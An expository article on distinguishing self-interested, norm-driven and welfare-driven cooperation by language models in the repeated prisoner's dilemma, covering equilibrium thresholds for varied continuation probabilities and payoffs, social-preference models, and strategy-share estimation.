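# Telling selfish from norm-driven cooperation in language models by varying the repeated prisoner's dilemma

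## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the question of motive

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950, during the Rand Corporation's work on game theory, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. Economists and biologists have since used the repeated version, in which the same two players meet round after round, to study how cooperation arises between parties who could exploit each other.

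In recent years, researchers have had large language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma too. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites a series of studies in which models cooperate substantially more than people do. A high cooperation rate doesn't show why a model cooperates. It might cooperate because cooperation earns it more points, because it follows a rule against exploiting a cooperative partner, or because it counts the partner's points along with its own. The reason matters in practice because a model that cooperates only to earn more points should stop when cooperation no longer earns more.

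### The stage game and the match

One round of the game is called the stage game. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player receives T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his work in the early 1980s. The table lists the player's own points first.

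| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Experimenters often also require that 2R exceed T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round.

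A match is the whole repeated game against one partner, and it needs a rule for ending. Under the most common rule, the match continues after each round with a fixed probability that the players know, called the continuation probability, δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) credits this rule to Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, who introduced it in 1978. The stopping probability is 1 − δ, so a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9, but no round is certain to be the last. The alternative is to announce the number of rounds in advance. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes an experiment that used both rules. Models played either with a δ of 0, 0.5 or 0.75 or for exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, so that the average length was the same under each rule. Each combination of ending rule and payoffs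 in such an experiment is called a cell.

### How the standard strategies answer a defection

A strategy specifies a move for every possible history of the match. Four simple strategies recur in the literature. Always Cooperate and Always Defect make the same move whatever the partner does. Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Grim cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the match.

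Their differences appear once something goes wrong. Suppose that a partner follows a fixed script over five rounds, cooperating (C) throughout except for a single defection (D) in round 2:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Player's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | C | D | C | C | C | | |
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | 12 | 17 |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | C | D | C | C | 14 | 14 |
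| Grim | C | C | D | D | D | 18 | 8 |
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | D | 21 | 1 |

Always Defect scores highest here only because the scripted partner never reacts. Against a partner who plays Grim, it would score 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 9, while steady cooperation would score 15.

Without the defection in round 2, the rows for Always Cooperate, Tit-for-Tat and Grim would be identical, with five cooperative moves and 15 points each. This makes it hard to infer a strategy from observed play. Anwar and Georgalos had people play matches at δ = 0.80 against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found that chat before a match raised the participants' cooperation from 49% to 84%. When participants could chat before every round, unconditional cooperation was the most common estimated strategy, at 40%. But few of these matches included any defection, so Anwar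 and Georgalos caution that the estimates show which strategies are consistent with the play but do not cleanly separate conditional from unconditional cooperators.

### Equilibrium in plain words

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round, but a match with a random end can have many. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, because a player who switched to cooperation would score 0 instead of 1 in each round they cooperated. Two Grim players are also in equilibrium if the match is likely enough to continue, because a player who defects gains 2 points once and then loses 2 in every later round.

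Nash equilibrium requires the two strategies to be best replies to each other only along the path of play they produce, so it allows threats that a player would be foolish to carry out. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard that the economist Reinhard Selten defended in 1975, requires them to be best replies to each other after every possible history. Grim meets this standard when δ is high. After a defection, both Grim players expect permanent defection, and the best reply to that is to defect.

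Tit-for-Tat generally does not meet it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose one of two Tit-for-Tat players defects by mistake. The other copies the defection a round later, the first copies that, and each player alternates between 5 points and 0 for the rest of the match, averaging 2.5 a round. If the match is likely to last, the player who was defected against would do better to overlook the mistake and return to 3 points a round. A self-interested player would then not want to carry out Tit-for-Tat's threat to retaliate.

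Announcing the last round changes the theory, making Always Defect on both sides the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Nothing follows the last round, so it is an ordinary stage game and both players defect. Cooperation in the round before it therefore can't be rewarded later, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Human players seldom follow the argument all the way. According to the same encyclopedia, they behave in long matches of known length much as they do in matches of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. A player who cooperates conditionally up to a chosen round and defects from then on is using a cooperate-until strategy.

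### Three motives

A self-interested player cares only about its own total points. A norm-driven player ignores the points and follows a rule of conduct, such as never defecting on a partner who cooperated in the previous round. A welfare-driven player also values the partner's points. If it weighs both players' points equally, mutual cooperation is worth 6 in the payoff table above, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Such a player does better by cooperating, whatever the partner does, even in a single round.

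These correspond to three kinds of objective that a model may have learned. A strategic objective rewards the model's own points, a deontological one penalises breaking a rule, and a utilitarian one rewards the sum of both players' points. A developer can deliberately train a model on any of the three, but with a general-purpose chat model, an observer has to infer the objective from the model's choices. "Motive" here means whatever those choices depend on, and does not imply experience or intention in the human sense.

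Motives and strategies do not correspond one to one. In the five-round example, Tit-for-Tat defects only in round 3, right after its partner defects, which the rule against defecting on a cooperator permits. Grim breaks the rule in rounds 4 and 5, when the partner has gone back to cooperating. Always Cooperate never breaks it, but a welfare-driven player with equal weights would choose the same five moves. A self-interested player could sensibly adopt almost any of these strategies, depending on δ and on what it expects of its partner.

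### Why one cell cannot separate them

In a cell with the usual payoffs, δ = 0.9 and a partner who plays Grim, a self-interested player cooperates because defecting would gain it 2 points now and lose it 2 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect. The norm-driven player never has permission to defect because its partner never defects, provided that it opened with cooperation, which the rule does not specify. The welfare-driven player prefers the joint 6 points from mutual cooperation to the 5 from one-sided defection in every round. All three players therefore cooperate with their partner throughout, with an expected 30 points for the player and a joint total of 60. Their cooperation rates, scores and welfare measures are the same, and a thousand more matches in the same cell would not distinguish their motives.

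Published results show how hard it is to infer a motive from cooperation. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told each model that the interaction would last "several rounds" and that its reward was the total of its own points, and they asked for each decision 50 times. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 cooperated in the first round every time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times. All five kept cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. The main differences appeared after a defection. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials after its partner had exploited it, while the other four never did. After mutual defection, Claude always returned to cooperation and GPT-4o never did. These differences in strategy still don't establish the motive. Claude might have returned to cooperation because it follows a forgiving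 norm, or because it was trying to get back to 3 points a round while losing as few points as possible.

Some researchers have nevertheless inferred models' values directly from their cooperation rates. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three older models play 100-round games against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than the literature reports for people, which the researchers treat as a sign of favourable alignment with positive values. But they had prompted the models to collect as many points as possible in the long run. A model could have cooperated to maximise its points if it mistook its random opponent for one who reciprocates.

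### Moving the game across the line

The remedy is to keep the model, the wording and the partner's strategy fixed and change the game so that self-interest supports cooperation in some conditions but not in others. An experimenter can lower δ, announce the last round or alter the payoffs. At δ = 0.1, defection still gains 2 points immediately, but the expected later loss shrinks to about 0.2, so no threat can keep a self-interested player cooperating. Its runs should therefore shift from Tit-for-Tat and Grim to Always Defect. The rule against defecting on a cooperator is the same at δ = 0.1 as at δ = 0.9, so a norm-driven player's strategy shares should not change. A welfare-driven player that weights both players' payoffs equally should also keep the same shares when δ changes, but a change in payoffs can shift them, because exploiting a cooperator yields a larger joint total than cooperating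 with one once T + S exceeds 2R.

The design comes from experiments with people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, recruited 266 students at New York University and combined continuation probabilities (δ) of 1/2 and 3/4 with R values of 32, 40 and 48. The other payoffs stayed at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. When δ was 1/2 and R was 32, defection was the only equilibrium action, and cooperation declined with experience to the low levels seen in single-round games. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in the other five combinations, but in some of them it stayed low even after the students had played dozens of matches.

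A self-interested player who understands the game should defect where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium. Where it can be, such a player may cooperate or defect, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Cooperation that persists in the unfavourable cells is therefore informative about motive, whereas defection in the favourable cells does not count against self-interest. The comparison with people is limited because the students learned over many matches what each cell rewarded, and a model that begins every match with an empty context has no such experience.

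### What a strategy share means for one model

The key measure is the strategy share, the estimated fraction of play that follows a given strategy. In an experiment with students, this is a fraction of people, so a share of 0.4 for Tit-for-Tat means that roughly four in ten students played it. With a single language model, it is a fraction of runs, where each run is a new match with the same model and prompt.

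Runs differ partly because a model draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. Fontana and colleagues set it to 0.7, repeated each game 100 times and averaged the strategy scores over the resulting histories. Pal and colleagues chose settings that make output nearly deterministic, so one strategy can take almost the whole share simply because the draws hardly vary. Runs also differ because the partners do. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 played with many different people. Tit-for-Tat described its play best in every treatment, and Grim also had a sizeable share when chat took place only before the match.

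A share of 0.6 for Tit-for-Tat thus describes how one model divides its play under one prompt, at one temperature and against one set of partners. It does not mean that six in ten models reciprocate, or that the model is six-tenths norm-driven. More runs make the figure more precise, but only for those conditions.

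## When cooperation is an equilibrium, by what the player values

Varying the game separates selfish from norm-driven cooperation only if the experimenter knows in which conditions cooperation can be an equilibrium. For a self-interested player, this depends only on δ and the payoffs. A player who also values the partner's points, or who dislikes exploiting a cooperator, can sustain cooperation at a lower δ, or at any δ if the concern is strong enough.

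### The self-interested threshold

Suppose that the partner plays Grim. A player who always cooperates earns R in every round, and since a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, the expected total is R/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns T once. The partner then defects for good, so the player can do no better than to defect as well and collect P in each of the δ/(1 − δ) further rounds it can expect. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

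R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this equilibrium threshold is 2/4, or 0.50. At exactly δ = 0.50, cooperating and defecting each earn an expected 6 points. The comparison is the same in every later round, because a match that has lasted ten rounds has the same expected number of rounds left as one that has just begun. Doubling all the payoffs, or adding the same number to each, does not change the threshold.

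The calculation uses Grim because permanent defection is the harshest threat a partner can make, since a player can always secure at least P a round by defecting. If Grim cannot sustain steady mutual cooperation from a self-interested player, no other strategy can. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment with students, the threshold for δ was 0.72 when mutual cooperation paid 32 points, 0.40 when it paid 40 and 0.08 when it paid 48. Only the treatment that paid 32 points with δ = 1/2 fell below its threshold.

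Below the threshold, self-interested players may still be able to cooperate by taking turns, defecting on each other in alternate rounds. The player whose turn it is to be exploited gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, if there is one. If refusing would lead to permanent mutual defection, it would get 1 in each round. Over the two rounds, accepting is worth 5δ and refusing 1 + δ, so turn-taking can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.25. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment at δ = 0.5 in which one payoff table allowed only this kind of cooperation, and there was some evidence that people used it. An experimenter who looked only at the cooperation rate would record turn-taking as 50% cooperation and might mistake it for a weak norm. Self-interest rules out both forms of cooperation only in cells where δ is below 0.25.

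### The belief needed to cooperate

Above the threshold, cooperation is consistent with self-interest but not predicted by it, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any δ. Sufficiently patient players can also sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves, a result known as the folk theorem.

What a self-interested player should do depends on what it expects from its partner. Economists usually simplify the problem to a choice between Grim and Always Defect. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, justify the choice of Grim on the grounds that it can sustain full cooperation, works at a lower δ than any other cooperative strategy, and loses points to a defector in only one round. At δ = 0.75, where a match lasts four rounds on average, the player's expected totals are:

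| | Partner plays Grim | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Grim** | 12 | 3 |
| **Player plays Always Defect** | 8 | 4 |

Compared with always defecting, playing Grim gains the player 4 points if the partner also plays Grim and loses 1 point if the partner always defects. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability that the partner plays Grim is 0.20. A player who thinks the probability is lower should always defect. The range of beliefs from 0 to 0.20 is called the basin of attraction of Always Defect. The larger it is, the more confident a player must be that the partner will play Grim for cooperation to be worthwhile.

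For any payoffs, the critical belief is

p* = (1 − δ)(P − S) / [(R − P) − (1 − δ)(T + S − 2P)],

provided that δ is at or above the equilibrium threshold. For 5, 3, 1 and 0 it simplifies to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). A self-interested player at δ = 0.50 must be certain that its partner plays Grim. The required probability falls to 0.69 at δ = 0.55, 0.50 at δ = 0.60 and 0.06 at δ = 0.90. Below the equilibrium threshold, no belief about the partner makes Grim worthwhile, so the basin covers every belief from 0 to 1.

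Risk dominance uses a belief of one half as its dividing line. Grim is risk-dominant if it is the better reply to a partner equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect. Adding up the player's totals against the two kinds of partner gives

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ) + P/(1 − δ).

The terms for permanent punishment cancel, leaving R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S). The risk-dominance threshold is therefore δ ≥ (T + P − S − R)/(T − S), which is 0.60 for the usual payoffs. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 to choose between equilibria, and later economists adapted it to repeated games.

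The payoff S, which a player receives for cooperating with a defector, appears in the risk-dominance threshold but not in the equilibrium threshold. In the equilibrium calculation, the partner starts by cooperating, so the player never expects to receive S. If S fell from 0 to −15, the equilibrium threshold would stay at 0.50, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.90. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette includes an experiment with equivalent payoffs, in which people rarely cooperated at δ = 0.75.

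Values of δ between 0.50 and 0.60 are therefore poor choices for testing a language model. In that range, a self-interested model could defect in every round simply because of the risk that its partner will defect. The contrast between cells is sharper if one has a δ well above 0.60 and the other below 0.25.

An experimenter can also remove doubt about the partner's strategy. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots they knew were using Grim. Against such a partner, a self-interested player who understands the game should cooperate when δ is above the equilibrium threshold and defect when it is below.

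### Giving weight to the partner's points

Now suppose that the player values its own points plus a times the partner's points, where a lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 is pure self-interest, and a weight of 1 counts both players equally. The stage game then has these values for the player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 + a |

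Putting these values into the Grim calculation gives a threshold of (2 − 3a)/(4 − a). Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, derive the general formula and work through an example with twice these payoffs. A weight of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 1.4/3.8, or about 0.37. Defection is less attractive because the player's utility includes part of the partner's loss.

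The same mild concern has a larger effect on the belief needed to cooperate. At a = 0.2, the risk-dominance threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.40. At δ = 0.50, Grim is worthwhile if the partner has a one in six chance of playing it, whereas a self-interested player would need to be certain that the partner will play it. A model with a slight concern for its partner could therefore cooperate reliably in a cell where a self-interested model would not, and still stop cooperating when δ fell further.

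The Grim formula works only up to a = 0.25. Above that weight, 5a exceeds 1 + a, so the player would rather cooperate with a defector than join in mutual defection, losing one point but giving its partner four more. It therefore can't credibly threaten permanent defection. Bernheim and Stark similarly showed in 1988 that altruism can damage long-run cooperation by weakening punishments.

When a is at least 2/3, cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does, so the player needs no threat to keep cooperating. When a is between 1/4 and 2/3, the player prefers to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. Alger and Weibull find that no δ sustains cooperation for these values of a, but they analyze only Grim.

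Players can sustain cooperation with a different punishment, in which the offender cooperates for the rest of the match while the partner defects. Both are then choosing their best reply, so the threat is credible, and the offender receives 5a per round instead of 3 + 3a. Repeating the earlier comparison with this punishment gives a threshold of (2 − 3a)/(5 − 5a). It starts at 0.33 when a = 0.25, where it equals the Grim threshold, and falls to 0.20 at a = 0.5 and zero at a = 2/3. However, the two players would have to agree on this lopsided punishment, which makes it less likely in practice than Grim.

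If δ is too low even for that, players with an intermediate weight don't settle into mutual defection. For two players with a = 0.5, there is an equilibrium of a single round in which each cooperates with probability 2/3. A cooperation rate between 0 and 100% at very low δ could therefore come from consistent concern for the partner rather than confusion about the rules.

How much a player must care about its partner for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium of a single round depends on the payoffs, so saying that a model cares "strongly" about its partner means little without the payoff table. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and the partner loses 3, so the necessary weight on the partner's payoff is 0.67. Another example from Alger and Weibull is equivalent to payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. In that game the defector gains 1 point and the partner loses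 4, so a weight of 0.25 is enough.

These formulas assume that both players have the same weight, as they might when a model plays a copy of itself. If the players differ, mutual cooperation requires δ to be high enough for both. A self-interested player still needs δ ≥ 0.50, however generous its partner is, because the partner's generosity doesn't reduce the 2-point gain from exploiting it.

### Asking what would happen if both did the same

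A player can have moral concerns without valuing the partner's points. Alger and Weibull also analyse *Homo moralis*, a player who gives some weight to the payoff it would receive if its partner acted as it does. They call this motive partly Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

Let k be this weight, applied to the move in each round. The player values defecting on a cooperator at (1 − k) × 5 + k × 1, or 5 − 4k, because it gives weight k to the 1 point it would earn if both defected. It values cooperating with a defector at 3k. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection keep their values of 3 and 1, since both players already make the same move.

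The Grim threshold is then (2 − 4k)/(4 − 4k). A weight of k = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.375, close to the result for the same weight on the partner's points. The formula holds up to k = 1/3, where 3k reaches 1 and the player is no longer willing to punish defection by defecting. Between k = 1/3 and k = 1/2, only an uneven punishment like the one described for altruists can sustain full cooperation, and the threshold is (2 − 4k)/(5 − 7k). From k = 1/2, cooperation is the better move whatever the partner does.

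Removing the temptation to defect here takes a Kantian weight of 0.50 or an altruistic weight of 0.67. An altruist weighs the 3 points that the partner loses from defection, while a Kantian weighs the 4-point difference between the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator and for mutual defection. If the partner lost more than that difference from being exploited in another game, altruism would need the smaller weight.

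Unlike a player following a fixed rule, a player with a Kantian weight compares payoffs, so whether it defects depends on the size of the temptation and, at a low weight, on δ. A model that reasons about what would happen if everyone defected could therefore change its behaviour at a threshold.

### Guilt and envy

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In the two-player version, a player subtracts from their payoff a penalty for being ahead, often called guilt, or for being behind, often called envy. With guilt weight b and envy weight e, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 5b, and cooperating with a defector is worth −5e. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection each give both players the same payoff, so their values remain 3 and 1.

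The equilibrium threshold becomes (2 − 5b)/(4 − 5b), which is 0.33 for a guilt weight of 0.2 and reaches zero at b = 0.4. At or above that weight, a player gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, even in a single round. But unlike a strong altruist, it still prefers to defect if it expects its partner to defect, because being exploited would lose it a point and leave it behind its partner. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however strong the guilt, so the Grim formula doesn't need the upper limit it needed for altruism.

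In *Patience or Fairness?*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012) describe fairness as a substitute for patience because fairness concerns can sustain cooperation at a lower discount factor (δ here), which measures how much future rounds count. They also find that cooperation is possible over a wider range of parameters when the players know each other's social preferences. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), they show that mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the stage game if even one player cares too little about inequality. That player would exploit a cooperator, and the other, expecting this, would defect.

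Envy does not affect the equilibrium threshold, but it raises the risk-dominance threshold to (3 − 5b + 5e)/(5 − 5b + 5e). With guilt and envy both at 0.2, for example, the equilibrium threshold drops to 0.33 because the player has less reason to exploit others. The risk-dominance threshold stays at 0.60 because the player is just as wary of being exploited.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) estimated guilt, envy and Kantian weights for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran 50 sessions of 18 one-shot games with no memory between them. Six of the games were prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player responds to the first player's move. They compared the model with 112 people from an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

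| | Envy | Guilt | Kantian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

If these weights carried over to a repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, GPT-4o's guilt weight would be well above the 0.40 that removes the temptation to exploit, so cooperation would be an equilibrium at any δ. For a player with the average human weights, the equilibrium threshold would fall to 0.17, but the risk-dominance threshold would fall only to 0.49, mainly because envy makes a failed attempt at cooperation worse for the player.

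Simple altruism poorly describes the GPT-4o choices behind the estimates. In the game with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, the model as second player always cooperated if the first player had cooperated, and never if the first had defected. An altruist would need a weight of at least 0.78 to cooperate with the cooperator, but no more than 0.14 to defect against the defector. A guilt weight above 0.44 is consistent with both choices.

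Lu and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as the model's true preferences. GPT-4o's choices barely changed with the payoffs, and they suggest it may have been following a fixed rule to cooperate when possible. But it rarely cooperated after a defection, so a rule against defecting on cooperators fits better. On the same tasks, the smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas, so high guilt is not a general property of language models.

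### A fixed rule

A player with a fixed rule against defecting on a cooperator has no threshold, because its decision does not depend on δ or the payoffs. Once both players have cooperated, this player keeps cooperating until its partner defects, even in a round it knows is the last.

The rule does not cover the opening move, so a player could defect in the first round at low δ for selfish reasons and still follow the rule from the second round on. First-round cooperation is therefore a weaker measure of the norm than how often the player defects right after its partner cooperates.

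A player may weigh a norm against points instead of always following it. Suppose it loses c points of value each time its defection meets cooperation. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth 5 − c, and the threshold is (2 − c)/(4 − c). With one payoff table, this penalty is indistinguishable from guilt with a weight of c/5. A penalty of 1 point lowers the threshold to 0.33, and a penalty of at least 2 points removes it. A model trained with a small penalty for breaking a rule could therefore look self-interested when δ changes, even though the rule influences its choices. Only changing the payoffs can distinguish the penalty from guilt, because guilt grows with the gap between the players' points and a fixed penalty does not.

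### What each motive predicts

Mild concern for others moves the point at which cooperation breaks down, and only strong concern or a fixed rule removes it. Cooperation just below δ = 0.50 is therefore weak evidence for a norm. The formulas can be turned around to show how much concern would be enough to sustain mutual cooperation in a given cell:

| What the player values besides its own points | Weight needed at δ = 0.4 | Weight needed at δ = 0.1 | Weight needed in a single round |
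|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's points (a) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The payoff if both did the same (k) | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Not being ahead (b) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The weights for a and k at δ = 0.1 assume the uneven punishment, since Grim is not credible at those levels. At δ = 0.4, small weights that many people would have are enough under all three models. At δ = 0.1, the required weights are nearly as large as those that sustain cooperation in a single round. If a language model that understands the game keeps cooperating at δ = 0.1, self-interest and mild concern are both poor explanations. The result still would not distinguish a fixed rule from strong guilt or strong concern for the partner's points.

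The model's response to defection helps to distinguish these motives. A player that puts enough weight on its partner's points keeps cooperating with a defector, even though this lowers its own score. Guilt alone gives no reason to do so, and the rule permits retaliation but doesn't require it. Retaliation is therefore evidence against strong altruism, while unconditional cooperation is compatible with both altruism and the rule. Distinguishing altruism from the rule requires payoffs under which exploiting a cooperator raises the joint total.

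When the last round is announced, players with only self-interest or mild concern defect throughout, by backward induction. Players with strong guilt can cooperate to the end because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in the final round. Similarly, in *Fairness in Repeated Games*, players who want to repay kindness and punish unkindness can cooperate in every round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

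Uncertainty about the partner complicates this comparison, because a selfish player may cooperate early to protect its reputation. In *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013), a player who doesn't care about fairness cooperates at first to pass for one who does. *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) therefore compares a theory of purely selfish reputation-building with three that each add altruism, a sense of duty or a taste for efficiency. The experiment varies how quickly the rewards decline over the match, since the four theories predict different responses.

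The table below gives the predictions for two players with the same motive and the usual payoffs. "Conditional cooperation" covers Grim and similar strategies that punish defection. The entries leave out turn-taking, which is possible from δ = 0.25 for self-interested players and from about 0.05 for altruists with a weight of 0.2. The entries for the fixed rule apply when both players open with cooperation.

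| Motive | δ = 0.9, above the self-interested threshold | δ = 0.4, just below it | δ = 0.1, far below it | Known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-interest** | Conditional cooperation or Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect, or cooperate-until to protect a reputation |
| **Mild concern** (a, k or b = 0.2) | Conditional cooperation or Always Defect | Conditional cooperation or Always Defect | Always Defect | Always Defect, or cooperate-until to protect a reputation |
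| **Intermediate altruism** (a = 0.5) | Conditional cooperation with uneven punishment, or partial cooperation | Conditional cooperation with uneven punishment, or partial cooperation | Partial cooperation | Partial cooperation in the last round |
| **Strong guilt** (b above 0.4) | Conditional cooperation or Always Defect | Conditional cooperation or Always Defect | Conditional cooperation or Always Defect | Cooperation to the end or Always Defect |
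| **Strong altruistic or Kantian concern** (a above 0.67 or k above 0.5) | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate | Always Cooperate |
| **Fixed rule against defecting on a cooperator** | Tit-for-Tat or Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat or Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat or Always Cooperate | Tit-for-Tat or Always Cooperate, including in the last round |

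## Estimating strategy shares and comparing them across games

Each motive predicts certain strategies, but an experimenter sees only moves. Economists infer strategies from moves with the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in their 2011 experiment with students. The analyst lists candidate strategies and finds the shares that make the observed moves most likely. The method works well when matches are long and include some defections. Lowering δ shortens matches, and matches with cooperative partners contain few defections, so the estimates can be weakest in the cells that matter most.

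### The likelihood

The analyst first chooses the candidate strategies. Anwar and Georgalos used six: the four standard strategies, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and T2. Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates in the first round and after any round in which both players made the same move, and otherwise defects. T2 responds to a defection by defecting for two rounds, then returns to cooperation.

SFEM assumes that each run follows one candidate from start to finish but makes errors. In every round, the player makes the prescribed move with probability 1 − γ and the opposite move with probability γ, the error rate. For each run and each candidate, the analyst goes through the match round by round, works out what the candidate would have done given the history so far, and counts the rounds that fit (f) and those that don't (e). If run i follows candidate k, the probability of its moves is

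(1 − γ)^f × γ^e.

Since nobody knows which candidate a run follows, the analyst computes this probability for every candidate, multiplies each by that candidate's share π, and adds up the results. The log-likelihood of all the data is the sum over runs:

ln L = Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ πₖ (1 − γ)^fᵢₖ γ^eᵢₖ ].

A computer then searches for the shares and error rate that maximize this number, given that no share can be negative and the shares must add up to 1.

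Suppose a model plays ten five-round runs against the scripted partner from the earlier example, which defects only in round 2. The candidate strategies are Tit-for-Tat, which would play C C D C C, and Grim, which would play C C D D D.

| Model's moves | Runs | Rounds that don't fit Tit-for-Tat | Rounds that don't fit Grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C D C C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C C D D D | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| C C D C D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

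With an error rate of 0.02, a run in the top row has probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, under Tit-for-Tat and 0.98³ × 0.02², or about 0.0004, under Grim. The run in the bottom row is equally likely under both strategies, so it doesn't affect the shares. The log-likelihood of all ten runs is −11.14 with equal shares of 0.50 and reaches its maximum of −10.63 when Tit-for-Tat has a share of 0.67 and Grim 0.33. The estimated error rate is 0.02, or one error in 50 rounds.

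If the analyst had left out Grim, Tit-for-Tat would be the only candidate, so its share would be 1. The seven moves that don't fit it would all count as errors, raising the error rate γ to 0.14. A high γ can therefore mean that a candidate is missing. At γ = 0.5, the candidates predict the moves no better than a coin flip would.

A shorter list of candidate strategies can be better. Anwar and Georgalos used six, although an earlier experiment with a similar design had used 24, because they worried that many candidates would overfit short histories. Each of their participants played 30 rounds over seven matches, all of which help identify that person's strategy. A language model's run is usually a single match, which lasts only five rounds on average at the same δ of 0.80.

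### Testing whether the shares differ

To compare two cells, the analyst can fit the data twice, once with separate strategy shares for each cell and once with the same shares for both. The R package *stratEst* (Dvorak, 2023) can run both fits. It can also keep the shares the same across cells while letting the error rate differ, which is useful because a model may make more errors in an unfamiliar cell without changing its strategy.

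Separate shares always fit at least as well as pooled ones, and twice the difference in log-likelihood measures the improvement. Suppose 16 of 20 runs in one cell clearly follow Tit-for-Tat and the other 4 Always Defect, and the split in a second cell is 10 and 10. The statistic is then 4.05, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level with two candidate strategies. The required value is higher with more candidates.

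Anwar and Georgalos instead tested each strategy's share separately, dividing the difference in share between two treatments by its standard error. Among people who could chat before every round, Tit-for-Tat had a share of 0.40 when the partner was another person and zero when it was GPT-5.2 (p = 0.001). Always Cooperate had a share of 0.15 with a human partner and 0.40 with GPT-5.2. With 54 people in each treatment, the 95% confidence interval for that 25-point difference ran from −1 to 52 points, which includes both no difference and a very large one.

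Confidence intervals are more useful than significance tests here because a fixed rule predicts no change between cells, and a small experiment that finds no significant change does not support that prediction. Estimating the difference between two cells to within ±10 percentage points takes about 190 runs per cell if the strategy's share is near 0.5 and every run is easy to classify.

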